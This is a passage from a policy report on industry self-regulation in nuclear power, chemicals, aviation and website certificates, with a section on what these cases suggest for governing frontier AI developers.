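For decades, almost nobody new entered the industry, so INPO rarely had to persuade anyone to join. That changed when technology investors began funding companies with new reactor designs. The Energy Department chose some of these companies for a pilot programme, and President Trump set a goal for reactors in the programme to sustain a nuclear reaction by July 4, 2026. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of the nine participants, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

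The supplier programme lets companies take part in some of INPO's activities without becoming members. Full members hold licences for nuclear plants and must submit to evaluations and grades. In April 2026 the programme had eleven reactor vendors, including established ones such as Westinghouse and newer ones such as TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had also signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five.

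A start-up outside the supplier programme has not necessarily rejected INPO, since many of these companies have only designs on paper and no plant for INPO to grade. But a good number intend to own and run their reactors themselves, as utilities have traditionally done. If they remain outside INPO once their reactors are running, they will be the first operators to do so.

Camacho asked the pilot companies about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

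Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors, and that INPO's model might need changes to suit them. In the meantime, Aalo would use INPO's best practices where they helped. This is reasonable for a small company but close to free riding, since Aalo would get much of the guidance without the inspections. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, suggested a simpler motive, that new companies are trying to make money and have not yet seen INPO save them any.

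Secrecy is another obstacle. Place told Gallier that developers understandably want to protect their designs, so INPO offers them non-disclosure agreements. He conceded to Camacho that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but he believes that most of its experience still applies, because people make similar mistakes in any control room and much of the equipment outside the reactor is the same. INPO has already worked with an unconventional gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay in China. It has also invited newcomers onto an advisory committee, where they can ask for changes. Place's main argument, which dates from 1979, was that an accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry.

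That argument has less force with a start-up than it had with Detroit Edison. A utility with several working reactors can lose billions if the public turns against nuclear power. A start-up can lose its investors' money that way too, but it may also run out of money if it builds too slowly.

The other pressures to join take effect late. A company without a reactor has no plant for NEIL to insure. The training rule applies to reactors licensed under the NRC's two established procedures, but the Energy Department authorises the pilot reactors, so the rule probably won't affect these companies until they seek commercial licences. Place admitted in January 2026 that INPO had not decided how to handle reactors in the pilot. Insurers and the NRC may well get most of the start-ups to join eventually, but the first reactors could be running before then. The NRC could add pressure by keeping heavier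 inspections for commercial operators that stay outside INPO, but it would then face the SEC's old problem of paying for a separate inspection programme for them.

### Would the same thing work for AI?

Several researchers have looked to INPO as a model for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from voluntary safety measures in nuclear power and aviation. They conclude that such measures can play an important part in governing frontier AI, because developers can apply their expertise and resources to new risks. They make five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

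INPO's history supports the case for expert inspectors. A government agency would struggle to staff every inspection with 20 people who know how to run a reactor, but INPO borrows them from its members. It is less clear whether AI developers would submit to such inspections, because the utilities did so under conditions that AI developers only partly share.

The most favourable condition is the small number of leading AI developers, whose heads could meet in one room, as the heads of the nuclear utilities do. But INPO's membership was stable largely because reactors took so long and cost so much to build that few new companies tried. New competitors enter AI far more often, some of them in other countries, and the pilot programme shows how quickly universal membership can come into doubt once newcomers arrive.

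It is less clear that AI developers share a common fate. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, which survives even disasters because governments and customers cannot do without it. AI may be closer to banking. After an accident, a company that relies on one developer's model would probably switch to a rival's. An accident bad enough to bring strict regulation of every developer would hurt the rivals too, but AI has not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

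Competition and secrecy are bigger problems. Ellis told his audience that utilities competed relatively little, used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, a federal regulator warned that companies might not let competitors' staff see their technology. AI developers have at least as much to protect. Engineers on loan from Google to inspect OpenAI would learn much that OpenAI wants to keep from Google. An AI institute would probably need its own permanent inspectors, and it would have to pay them enough to stop them leaving for the companies they inspect.

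The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is the regulator. Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the NRC, which can also order a reactor to stop. American AI developers need no comparable licence to train or release a model, so a member suspended by an AI institute could carry on much as before. The oil spill commission had a remedy for offshore drilling, since the government owns the seabed and could lease it only to companies that joined a safety institute. For AI, the nearest equivalents to those leases are probably government contracts and access to large amounts of computing power.

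## Chemicals: shared reputation and the Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry, like the nuclear industry, began to regulate itself after a disaster. But its trade association did not send inspectors to grade plants, and for more than a decade nobody outside the industry had to check what members told the association.

On December 3, 1984, a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident affected other chemical makers too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes an insurance broker who complained in 1985 that underwriters were treating even harmless chemical operations as if they were Bhopal's. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox,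 2000). Industry polls also found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

### A code without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Joining the association is voluntary, but every member has to adopt the programme. In the 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output by volume. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

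The original programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employ health, distribution, and "product stewardship", or care for a chemical after it leaves the plant. They prescribed procedures but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

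Under two of the codes, on distribution and product stewardship, members were supposed to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. This could have been a powerful way to reach firms that had not joined, because chemical companies buy a great deal from one another. But Barnett and King knew of only a few anecdotes about large members using their buying power to make suppliers comply.

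The association did little to enforce the codes even among members, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

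In 1992, campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group tested the programme's promise of openness by telephoning 192 plants owned by members and asking nine questions about their policies (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

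### Dirtier members, slower progress

King and Lenox made the first large comparison of members and outsiders. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, to which manufacturers above a certain size must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and worked out how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than that.

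Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to be larger and better known than outsiders, and more of their business was in chemicals. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also tended to be dirtier than outsiders of the same size and type.

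Responsible Care was a weak code that did nothing to keep polluters out, but it probably did not attract many of them. The 1990 comparison is thinner evidence of such attraction than it seems, because the association dates from 1872 and existing members had to adopt the code to stay. Most of the dirty firms in that comparison therefore did not choose the code separately. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than outsiders, although the link was weaker, and so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that polluters were rushing in or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations.

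Members also did not improve faster after joining. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1989, outsiders' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and outsiders was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few firms that changed status. The study is good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

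Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead if the firms that join are the ones that find it hardest to cut pollution. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If local officials in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow as a whole has more reason to join Responsible Care, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. A change in emissions at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to reflect the programme itself. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised King and Lenox's data on yearly output, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

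An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found no reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants compared with similar non-member plants, and in some versions of the analysis it found an increase of 7% to 9%. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimate changed too much between drafts to be considered precise, but neither version supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

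### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 at non-members' plants, but they were also larger and more hazardous. To separate the programme's effect from these differences, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's emissions that federal law already required it to control. A firm with a high share had to cut its pollution anyway, so joining Responsible Care would cost it less, and they argued that this share had no direct effect on accidents. They estimated that membership prevented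 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

There is some reason to doubt that figure. It is significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that members' plants would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100, almost four times the outsiders' rate. The estimates also conflict, because the implied rate without the programme is higher, at 6.70 per 100, for accidents that involved process failures or breaches of related safety rules, which are only a subset of all accidents. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but a more believable estimate is a reduction of 0.66 per 100, which came from a second method that matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme.

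Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation for why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. A company that prevents an explosion saves on liability and insurance, and often mainly needs more attention from its managers to do so. Responsible Care supplied some of that attention, because chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and faced pressure from their peers at regional meetings. Workers also have an interest in a safe plant. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and since the law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the register, a company often gained nothing by releasing less of them. On this account, a weak code can lead companies to take steps that already save them money, but not to spend money for the benefit of others.

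### Outside certification

The academic criticism seems to have had some effect. When a student newspaper reported the pollution findings, an association representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

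In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Members had to obtain it from 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years. They could choose between the association's own management system, RCMS, and RC14001, which combines Responsible Care with the ISO 14001 standard.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at 1,136 members' and non-members' plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the programme introduced third-party certification. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. In their 2014 draft, they had also found no significant safety benefit from membership after 1995. They suggested that the programme had helped mainly in its early years, or that non-members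 had since caught up.

The law may have helped outsiders do so. In 1992 federal workplace-safety regulators introduced a standard for preventing chemical accidents that applied regardless of membership in any association. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, the association recognised that federal regulation had caught up with its own requirements.

Certification may have done more to reduce pollution. Li and colleagues cite a working paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) as evidence that members' plants cut their emissions more than non-members' plants did after certification began. If that result holds, outside auditors mattered most where companies had little reason of their own to comply. But the finding is preliminary, and auditors certify a company's management system, not its plants' emissions.

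### Who benefits from a better reputation?

Even a programme that changes little inside the plants can improve an industry's reputation. Barnett and King tested this with share prices. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they predicted how every other firm's shares would have moved over the next five days, based on how those shares normally followed the market. They then compared the predictions with the actual movements.

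Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it lowered them by about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible. This is the best direct evidence that chemical companies shared a reputation, at least among investors, and that the damage one firm could do to the others changed over time.

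Showing that Responsible Care caused the recovery is harder. Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no support for that explanation. They also found that the improvement came from a fall in the harm that accidents at members' plants did to other firms. Before the programme, these accidents hurt other firms more than accidents at outsiders' plants did, but afterwards that gap disappeared. They think outreach helped, since members gave thousands of plant tours and the association spent millions on advertising. If so, the programme may have protected the industry's reputation without making its plants cleaner.

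When another firm had an accident, a member's shares fared no better than an outsider's. Investors either could not tell which companies had joined or did not think it mattered. Outsiders were therefore free riders who benefited from the calmer market without adopting any of the codes.

Some companies joined anyway, and their size helps to explain why. In the hypothetical industry of ten identical firms, safety spending of $10m a year saved the firm that paid for it only $4m. Suppose one company owned five of the ten. An accident at any of its firms would cost it $600m, made up of $200m at that firm and $100m at each of the other four. Cutting the risk by two percentage points would then save it $12m a year, so it would spend the $10m without any pressure. King and Lenox make the same argument about DuPont, which had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gained from joining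 whatever others did. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found evidence over ten years that firms took part to sustain a generally useful programme rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members.

Concern for reputation thus brought in the companies with the most to lose. It gave small, little-known producers very little reason to join, and the programme's success made staying out more comfortable. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, raises the possibility that most firms will comply voluntarily only if someone imposes the code on the minority that would otherwise free-ride. King and Lenox wanted informed outsiders, such as a regulator or independent certifiers, to administer the penalties.

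Outsiders cut their emissions faster than members after 1989, which suggests the opposite. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards the firms that had not joined. That is possible, but the public could not tell chemical companies apart, which makes it less likely. The emissions register is at least as likely an explanation. From 1987 it gave neighbours and journalists figures for individual plants, and owners had to report their emissions even if they did not belong to the association.

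## Airlines: a safety audit open to carriers outside the association

Simpson, Ortega and Trager studied aviation and nuclear power for lessons about AI. In aviation, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the global trade body for airlines, sells the same safety audit to members and non-members and publishes a register of every airline that passes. Members have to pass the audit, while non-members take it mainly because other airlines and some governments want to see the result.

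IATA launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. In 2006 it made the audit a condition of membership and gave its members until the end of 2008 to pass. IATA (2009) reported that nine airlines lost their membership for missing an earlier deadline and that eight more resigned. The American chemical makers' association was much more reluctant to expel members.

In May 2026 the register had 449 airlines, of which 94 (21%) were not members of the association, according to a fact sheet from IATA (2026). IATA (2023) had counted a higher share of non-members, 107 of 417 (26%). Some of those 107 may have joined since.

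### What the auditors check

The audit's 916 standards cover an airline's management, flight operations, dispatch, maintenance, cabin, ground handling, cargo and security. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024), an airline must have each required procedure in writing and follow it in practice. The auditors interview managers and staff and watch them work, so they have to visit during a week when the airline is flying. An audit takes at least 30 auditor-days, equivalent to six people working for five days, and the airline pays for all of it.

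When an airline fails a standard, the auditors record a finding. The airline then has 45 days to agree with IATA on a plan to address the root cause, and IATA checks the evidence that the airline has carried it out. An airline taking the audit for the first time has 12 months to close every finding and joins the register only after doing so. Registration lasts 24 months from the end of the on-site visit, so a newcomer that spends ten months on corrections gets only 14 months on the register.

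An airline renewing its registration must close its audit findings before its current registration expires, or IATA removes it from the registry. IATA can allow up to 120 extra days in extenuating circumstances, or accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days. Between audits, the airline must report any accident, serious incident, penalty from a regulator or serious financial trouble within 30 days. IATA can respond by suspending the airline, ordering another audit at the airline's expense, or removing it.

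The public can see only the register, which gives each airline's name, country and expiry date, and notes such as a suspension. The audit report belongs to the airline, which decides who may read it, and readers must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Passengers know more than the neighbours of a nuclear plant, but they cannot tell an airline that passed easily from one that needed a year of corrections.

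Accredited outside firms used to do many of the audits, but IATA now does them all. It therefore writes the standards, sells the audit, judges the result and keeps the register. That is a lot of power for a body with a commercial interest in the audit's reputation, although outside firms competing for airlines' business might have been more lenient.

Since 2022 IATA has been moving to audits that concentrate on each airline's main risks, and these seem to be tougher. It carried out 229 of them in 2025. They tested fewer standards than conventional audits but found, on average, twice as many failures, so the older method had probably missed a good deal at airlines already on the register.

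### Why non-members take it

Much of the pressure comes from code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats under its own flight number on a plane that another airline operates. A passenger who books with a well-known carrier may end up flying with one she has never heard of, and she will blame the well-known carrier if something goes wrong. That carrier therefore wants evidence that its partner is safe. IATA's audit is the main way to provide that evidence for many code-share deals, and all three global airline alliances and several regional associations require the audit.

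Airlines, like securities dealers, do a lot of business with one another, which they can withhold. An airline that sells all its own tickets has less to lose from this. When the register had only 125 airlines, an IATA official told Flight International, a trade magazine, that no low-cost or charter airline had yet signed up. Some did later, including the German holiday airline TUIfly.

An airline that refuses IATA's audit may still be inspected. Around 2010, big US airlines usually did a similar audit of unregistered partners themselves, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group. American Eagle, a regional carrier, was then the only code-share partner of American Airlines that had not registered. One of its vice presidents said the company had thought registration unnecessary until two years of news stories raised doubts about the safety of regional airlines. American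 Eagle was preparing for the audit when he spoke.

A few governments have gone further and made the audit compulsory, which is legal extension. Flight International reported that Chile, Egypt and Madagascar were requiring it to renew airworthiness certificates and that six other countries planned to. For a government with few inspectors, this is a cheap way to get airlines inspected. Most official support is weaker. IATA's memoranda with 31 aviation authorities acknowledge the audit's benefits but do not oblige any airline to undergo it.

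Insurers do not seem to have the role in aviation that NEIL has in nuclear power. IATA's fact sheet lists many users of the audit, including a body that sets sustainability accounting standards, but no insurers. Insurers may well consult the register when they price a policy, but there is little sign that they make registration a condition of cover.

### One audit, two airlines and a regulator

A US airline that wants to sell seats on a foreign partner's flights must show that the partner meets international safety standards. The *Codeshare Safety Program Guidelines* (2015), issued by the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Transportation, call for an on-site audit of the partner at least every 24 months. The US airline can do the audit itself or use one by an approved third party, and several US airlines can share a report. This is mutual recognition, in which one body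 accepts another's audit in place of its own.

Air Tahiti Nui, for example, is an approved partner of both Alaska Airlines and American Airlines, according to a list from GSA, the federal government's purchasing agency. The list does not show which audit the two airlines used. If they relied on IATA's, the chain would work like this:

1. IATA audits Air Tahiti Nui, confirms that it has corrected every finding and stores the report.
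2. Air Tahiti Nui gives Alaska and American permission to read the report.
3. Each US airline checks that the audit meets the requirements of its own FAA-accepted programme, and its safety director signs a statement that Air Tahiti Nui complies with international standards.
4. The FAA reviews the report and advises the Department of Transportation, which decides whether to approve each partnership.

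If the audit was wrong, Alaska and American are responsible. Under IATA's manual, an airline that relies on a shared audit is as responsible for it as if it had done the audit itself, and is also responsible for monitoring the partner between audits. The CAA's *AMC2 ORO.AOC.115(b) Code-share agreements* likewise keeps a UK airline legally responsible for checking its partner when it uses an outside auditor. The regulator can therefore hold the airline accountable, even though the airline may never have inspected the partner's planes. IATA, which did inspect them, accepts no responsibility for the decision to sell seats on them.

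The FAA's review is supposed to catch mistakes. In 2005 GAO found that the agency lacked proper controls to ensure that its reviewers were qualified and that foreign airlines had corrected their faults. About five years later, an FAA manager told the Flight Safety Foundation that the agency assessed every code-share audit IATA conducted and audited IATA itself.

Sharing an audit also removes the chance that a second auditor will notice what the first one missed. Suppose an audit misses a certain fault one time in five. If three airlines audited the same partner independently, all three would miss the fault only once in 125 times. Real audits are not fully independent, because auditors use similar checklists and read the same manuals, so sharing loses less than these figures suggest. One thorough audit may also be better than three hurried ones, but an audit that many airlines rely on needs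 to be considerably better than the ones it replaces.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, assesses foreign carriers itself before they may fly to the EU. According to EASA's *FAQ n.19583*, passing an industry audit can earn a carrier "a certain bonus rating" in this assessment but cannot replace it. EASA still requires an EU airline to have its foreign code-share partners audited, and the airline may use IATA's audit for this.

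### A lighter assessment for small aircraft

IATA has a second, less extensive programme, the IATA Standard Safety Assessment (ISSA), mainly for airlines whose planes weigh less than 5,700 kg at take-off, roughly the size of a 19-seat commuter plane. Its standards come from the main audit, and an airline that passes goes on a separate register for 24 months. IATA opened the assessment to non-commercial operators in 2023, and since 2025 airlines with both small and large planes have been able to combine the two audits.

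Only 13 airlines were on IATA's lighter register in April 2026. An earlier version of the list included Coastal Travels in Tanzania and Azul Conecta in Brazil. Uptake may be low because small operators like these have little money for audits, but more likely it is because few of their customers or partners ask for one. A lighter tier makes joining cheaper, but that does little to raise uptake if airlines lose nothing by staying out.

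### Are registered airlines safer?

Registered airlines have far fewer accidents per flight than unregistered ones. The table gives accidents per million flights from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). These figures include accidents that caused expensive damage but no deaths, such as a tail striking the runway. Only eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 were fatal.

| Group | 2025 | 2021–2025 |
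|---|---|---|
| Registered airlines | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Unregistered airlines | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| All jets | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| All turboprops | 4.08 | 3.70 |
| IATA members' turboprops | 1.08 | 1.16 |

Registered airlines' lower accident rate is some evidence that IATA's standards improve safety, but IATA overstates it in its fact sheet by treating it as proof. Registered airlines mostly fly jets, while unregistered airlines mostly fly turboprops, which are propeller planes with turbine engines. Turboprops have almost four times as many accidents per flight as jets.

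The type of plane is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since IATA's members have few accidents even with turboprops. But many of the worst turboprop records are in Africa and the former Soviet Union, where airports, weather services and government oversight may also be worse. Comparing airlines within the same region reduces this problem a little. In Africa, members had 1.60 accidents per million flights in 2025 and non-members had 22.62. In the Asia-Pacific region, non-members had the lower rate, 0.50 against 1.08 for members. These figures group airlines by IATA membership, so the non-members include airlines on the audit's register.

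The harder problem is that safer airlines may be more likely to register. A well-run airline has fewer findings to correct, so the audit costs it less, and it is more likely to want foreign partners. The 17 airlines that left IATA while the audit was becoming compulsory may have been among the weaker ones. If so, their departure would have improved the members' average without making any plane safer. Responsible Care had the opposite selection effect, because its members were dirtier than outsiders to begin with.

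Deaths are too rare for a single year's figures to show whether unregistered airlines are less safe. IATA put their fatality risk at 0.00 per million flights in 2024, below the world average of 0.06, and at 0.45 in 2025, above the world average of 0.17.

The register is useful to an airline choosing a partner if it picks out safer carriers, whether or not the audit made them safer. Passengers on unregistered airlines need to know whether the audit would make those airlines safer. It probably would to some extent, because an airline must correct its faults before it can register, but the published rates don't show by how much. A better test would compare the same airlines before and after their first audit, or look at countries that made the audit compulsory.

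### Sharing incident reports

IATA also runs the Incident Data Exchange, a worldwide database of safety and security incidents in the air, in the cabin and on the ground. IATA removes details that would identify the airline and shows participants only combined figures. Airlines, ground handlers and airports that provide ground services can take part without being IATA members.

Only airlines that contribute data get free tools for comparing their record with regional and global figures and for spotting problems at particular airports. IATA also discounts its data subscriptions for airlines that contribute to several of its databases, but it addresses that offer to members.

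Non-member airlines also take part. IATA's data-sharing programmes, which include this exchange and another for data recorded during flights, have 252 participants, of which 174 are on the audit register. The other 78 are almost certainly non-members, since members must be registered. Only 165 of the 449 registered airlines contribute to the incident exchange, so passing the audit does not mean that an airline shares its incident data.

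Anonymity makes it easier for an airline to report its own mistakes, because neither competitors nor journalists can use the report against it. But it also prevents an airline from using the exchange to find out whether a possible partner is dangerous. The airline still needs the audit for that, along with the separate rule requiring registered airlines to report accidents and serious incidents to IATA under their own names.

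## Website certificates: browser makers impose the rules on every issuer

An airline can refuse IATA's audit and keep flying, but a company that issues website certificates has much less choice about following its industry's rules, because its certificates are almost useless if browsers reject them. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body, writes the rules but cannot enforce them. The makers of the main browsers enforce them on every issuer they trust, whether or not it belongs to the Forum.

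### What a certificate is for

A person who opens a bank's website needs to know that the bank is at the other end, not someone who has intercepted the connection. A website certificate is a digital file that links the site's address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the address and then signs the certificate with its own secret key. The visitor's browser checks that signature before it treats the site as genuine, and usually shows a full-page warning if the check fails.

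A valid signature proves little if the issuer is careless, so each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers. An issuer normally keeps its most important key, the root, locked away and signs websites' certificates with intermediate keys that it has approved using the root. The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm* explains that anyone who obtains an intermediate key can make a fake certificate for any website. A bank that buys its certificates from a careful issuer is therefore still at risk if any other issuer on the list is careless.

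Website owners pay the issuers, but visitors suffer most when an issuer is careless. An owner mainly wants a certificate that is cheap and never needs replacing at short notice. Without outside pressure, an issuer could do well by cutting corners to please its customers.

Issuers and browser makers both belong to the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the Baseline Requirements. These rules cover, for example, how quickly an issuer must revoke (cancel) a faulty certificate. The Forum cannot punish an issuer that ignores them. But Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every issuer of website certificates that Chrome trusts to follow the latest version, whether or not the issuer has taken part in the Forum.

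### From admission to removal

An issuer that wants Chrome to trust its certificates applies through the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several operators of trusted lists set up together. It must show at least one complete outside audit. The public can then comment on the application before Google reviews it in detail and decides whether to accept it, according to Google's *Apply for Inclusion*.

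Once on the list, the issuer needs a full audit at least every 365 days, with no gaps between the periods audited. Since June 2026 it has also had to enter each website certificate in a public log before issuing it. Anyone can search these logs for mistakes.

When an issuer breaks a rule, it has to report this in public. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) define an incident as any failure to meet the issuer's own policies, the Forum's requirements, the database's policy or a browser maker's policy. Nobody has to be harmed. This is much broader than the definitions of an AI incident that require actual damage, and it spares the issuer from having to judge how serious a mistake was before reporting it. The version in force since March 20, 2026 has these time limits:

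| What has happened | What the issuer must do |
|---|---|
| It learns of an incident or a new audit finding | Publish a first report, or answer an outsider's report, within 72 hours |
| It has made its first disclosure | Publish a full report within 14 days |
| Somebody asks a question | Reply within 7 days |
| It finishes, changes or delays a promised fix | Update the report within 3 days |
| It misses a deadline for revoking certificates | File a separate report and update it at least every 7 days |

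Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* is stricter on the last point. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wants a report as soon as an issuer thinks it might miss a revocation deadline.

A full report has to include a timeline, the number of certificates affected and an analysis of root causes. The guidelines recommend methods such as asking "why" repeatedly until the answer goes beyond the immediate fault. If a programmer left out a field, for example, the report should explain why no test caught the omission. Each cause needs a fix with a due date and a way to measure whether the fix worked. A section headed "Where we got lucky?" covers some of the information that a near-miss report would contain. An issuer can report a dangerous security flaw privately, but has to make the report public once the danger has passed.

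Outsiders do much of the policing. Anyone with credible evidence can open a report on an issuer, and anyone can question the issuer's explanation or suggest a better fix. Participants may use accounts that hide their names and employers, partly to protect them from retaliation.

Many reports concern small matters. For example, an engineer posting as aaron (2026) reported that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, had missed a deadline for adding a statement to its policy document, though its staff knew about the deadline. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents between January 1 and May 20, 2024. The guidelines tell readers to give more weight to the quality of an issuer's reports than to their number. This is sensible because an issuer that expected punishment for every report would look less hard for its own mistakes.

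The final penalty is removal from the list, or a limit on which of the issuer's certificates the browser will accept.

### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

Entrust was one of the oldest issuers, and its customers included Chase Bank, according to *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024). In March 2024, after an alert from outside the company, Entrust discovered that about 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. For this type of certificate, the issuer also checks the customer's legal identity.

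The fault was minor, but the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. Entrust decided not to revoke them and kept issuing more with the same fault. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) summarises Entrust's reasons: the requirements were ambiguous, the missing link did not affect security, and replacing so many certificates would hurt customers. Entrust also said in the public incident report that it had drafted a Forum ballot to change the rule it had broken and was seeking members to endorse it, and a reader replied that the process didn't really work that way.

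Under pressure from such readers, Entrust stopped issuing the faulty certificates and agreed to revoke them. By May 1 it had revoked 55%. By then it had opened reports on several other failures:

- It took about 43 hours to send a preliminary report to the person who had raised the alarm, which was too slow under the Forum's rules.
- It had issued 1,176 certificates with the wrong technical purpose and had revoked only 26% of them by May 1.
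- It filed one incident report late because its staff were busy with the other incidents.

On May 7 Mozilla asked Entrust for a full explanation by June 7. Its letter called the original incidents "relatively minor" but said Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. Mozilla was also disappointed to see Entrust repeat similar failures from 2020. After those, Entrust had promised to stop deciding against revoking certificates, and to plan to revoke them within the required 24 hours or five days.

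Entrust delivered its explanation on time, and readers of Mozilla's public mailing list criticized it in detail. One pointed out that Entrust had marked a new "change control board" as complete without saying what the board would decide or how anyone could tell whether it worked. Others noticed that several of the promises from 2020 had reappeared almost unchanged.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, published on June 27, 2024, announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and no measurable progress. Mozilla followed on July 31. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) explained that Entrust's new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones it had broken.

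Entrust's membership in the CA/B Forum did not stop Chrome from deciding to distrust its certificates. Entrust told The Register, a technology news site, that it was disappointed "as a long-term member of the CA/B Forum community", in a statement quoted in SoylentNews' *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year*.

The browser makers let Entrust's customers keep using certificates they already had. Chrome accepted those issued up to November 11, 2024, Apple up to November 15 and Mozilla up to November 30, according to DigiCert, a competing issuer. A certificate could then last up to 398 days, so a website that renewed in late November could keep using Entrust in Firefox until the beginning of 2026. Businesses could also set Chrome on their own computers to keep trusting Entrust. The change still caused more disruption than intended, according to the title of SSLMate's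 *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended*.

Entrust arranged to keep serving its customers by checking applicants on behalf of SSL.com, an issuer that the browsers still trusted and that would be responsible for any mistakes. It later sold its certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025).

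### A faster removal in 2026

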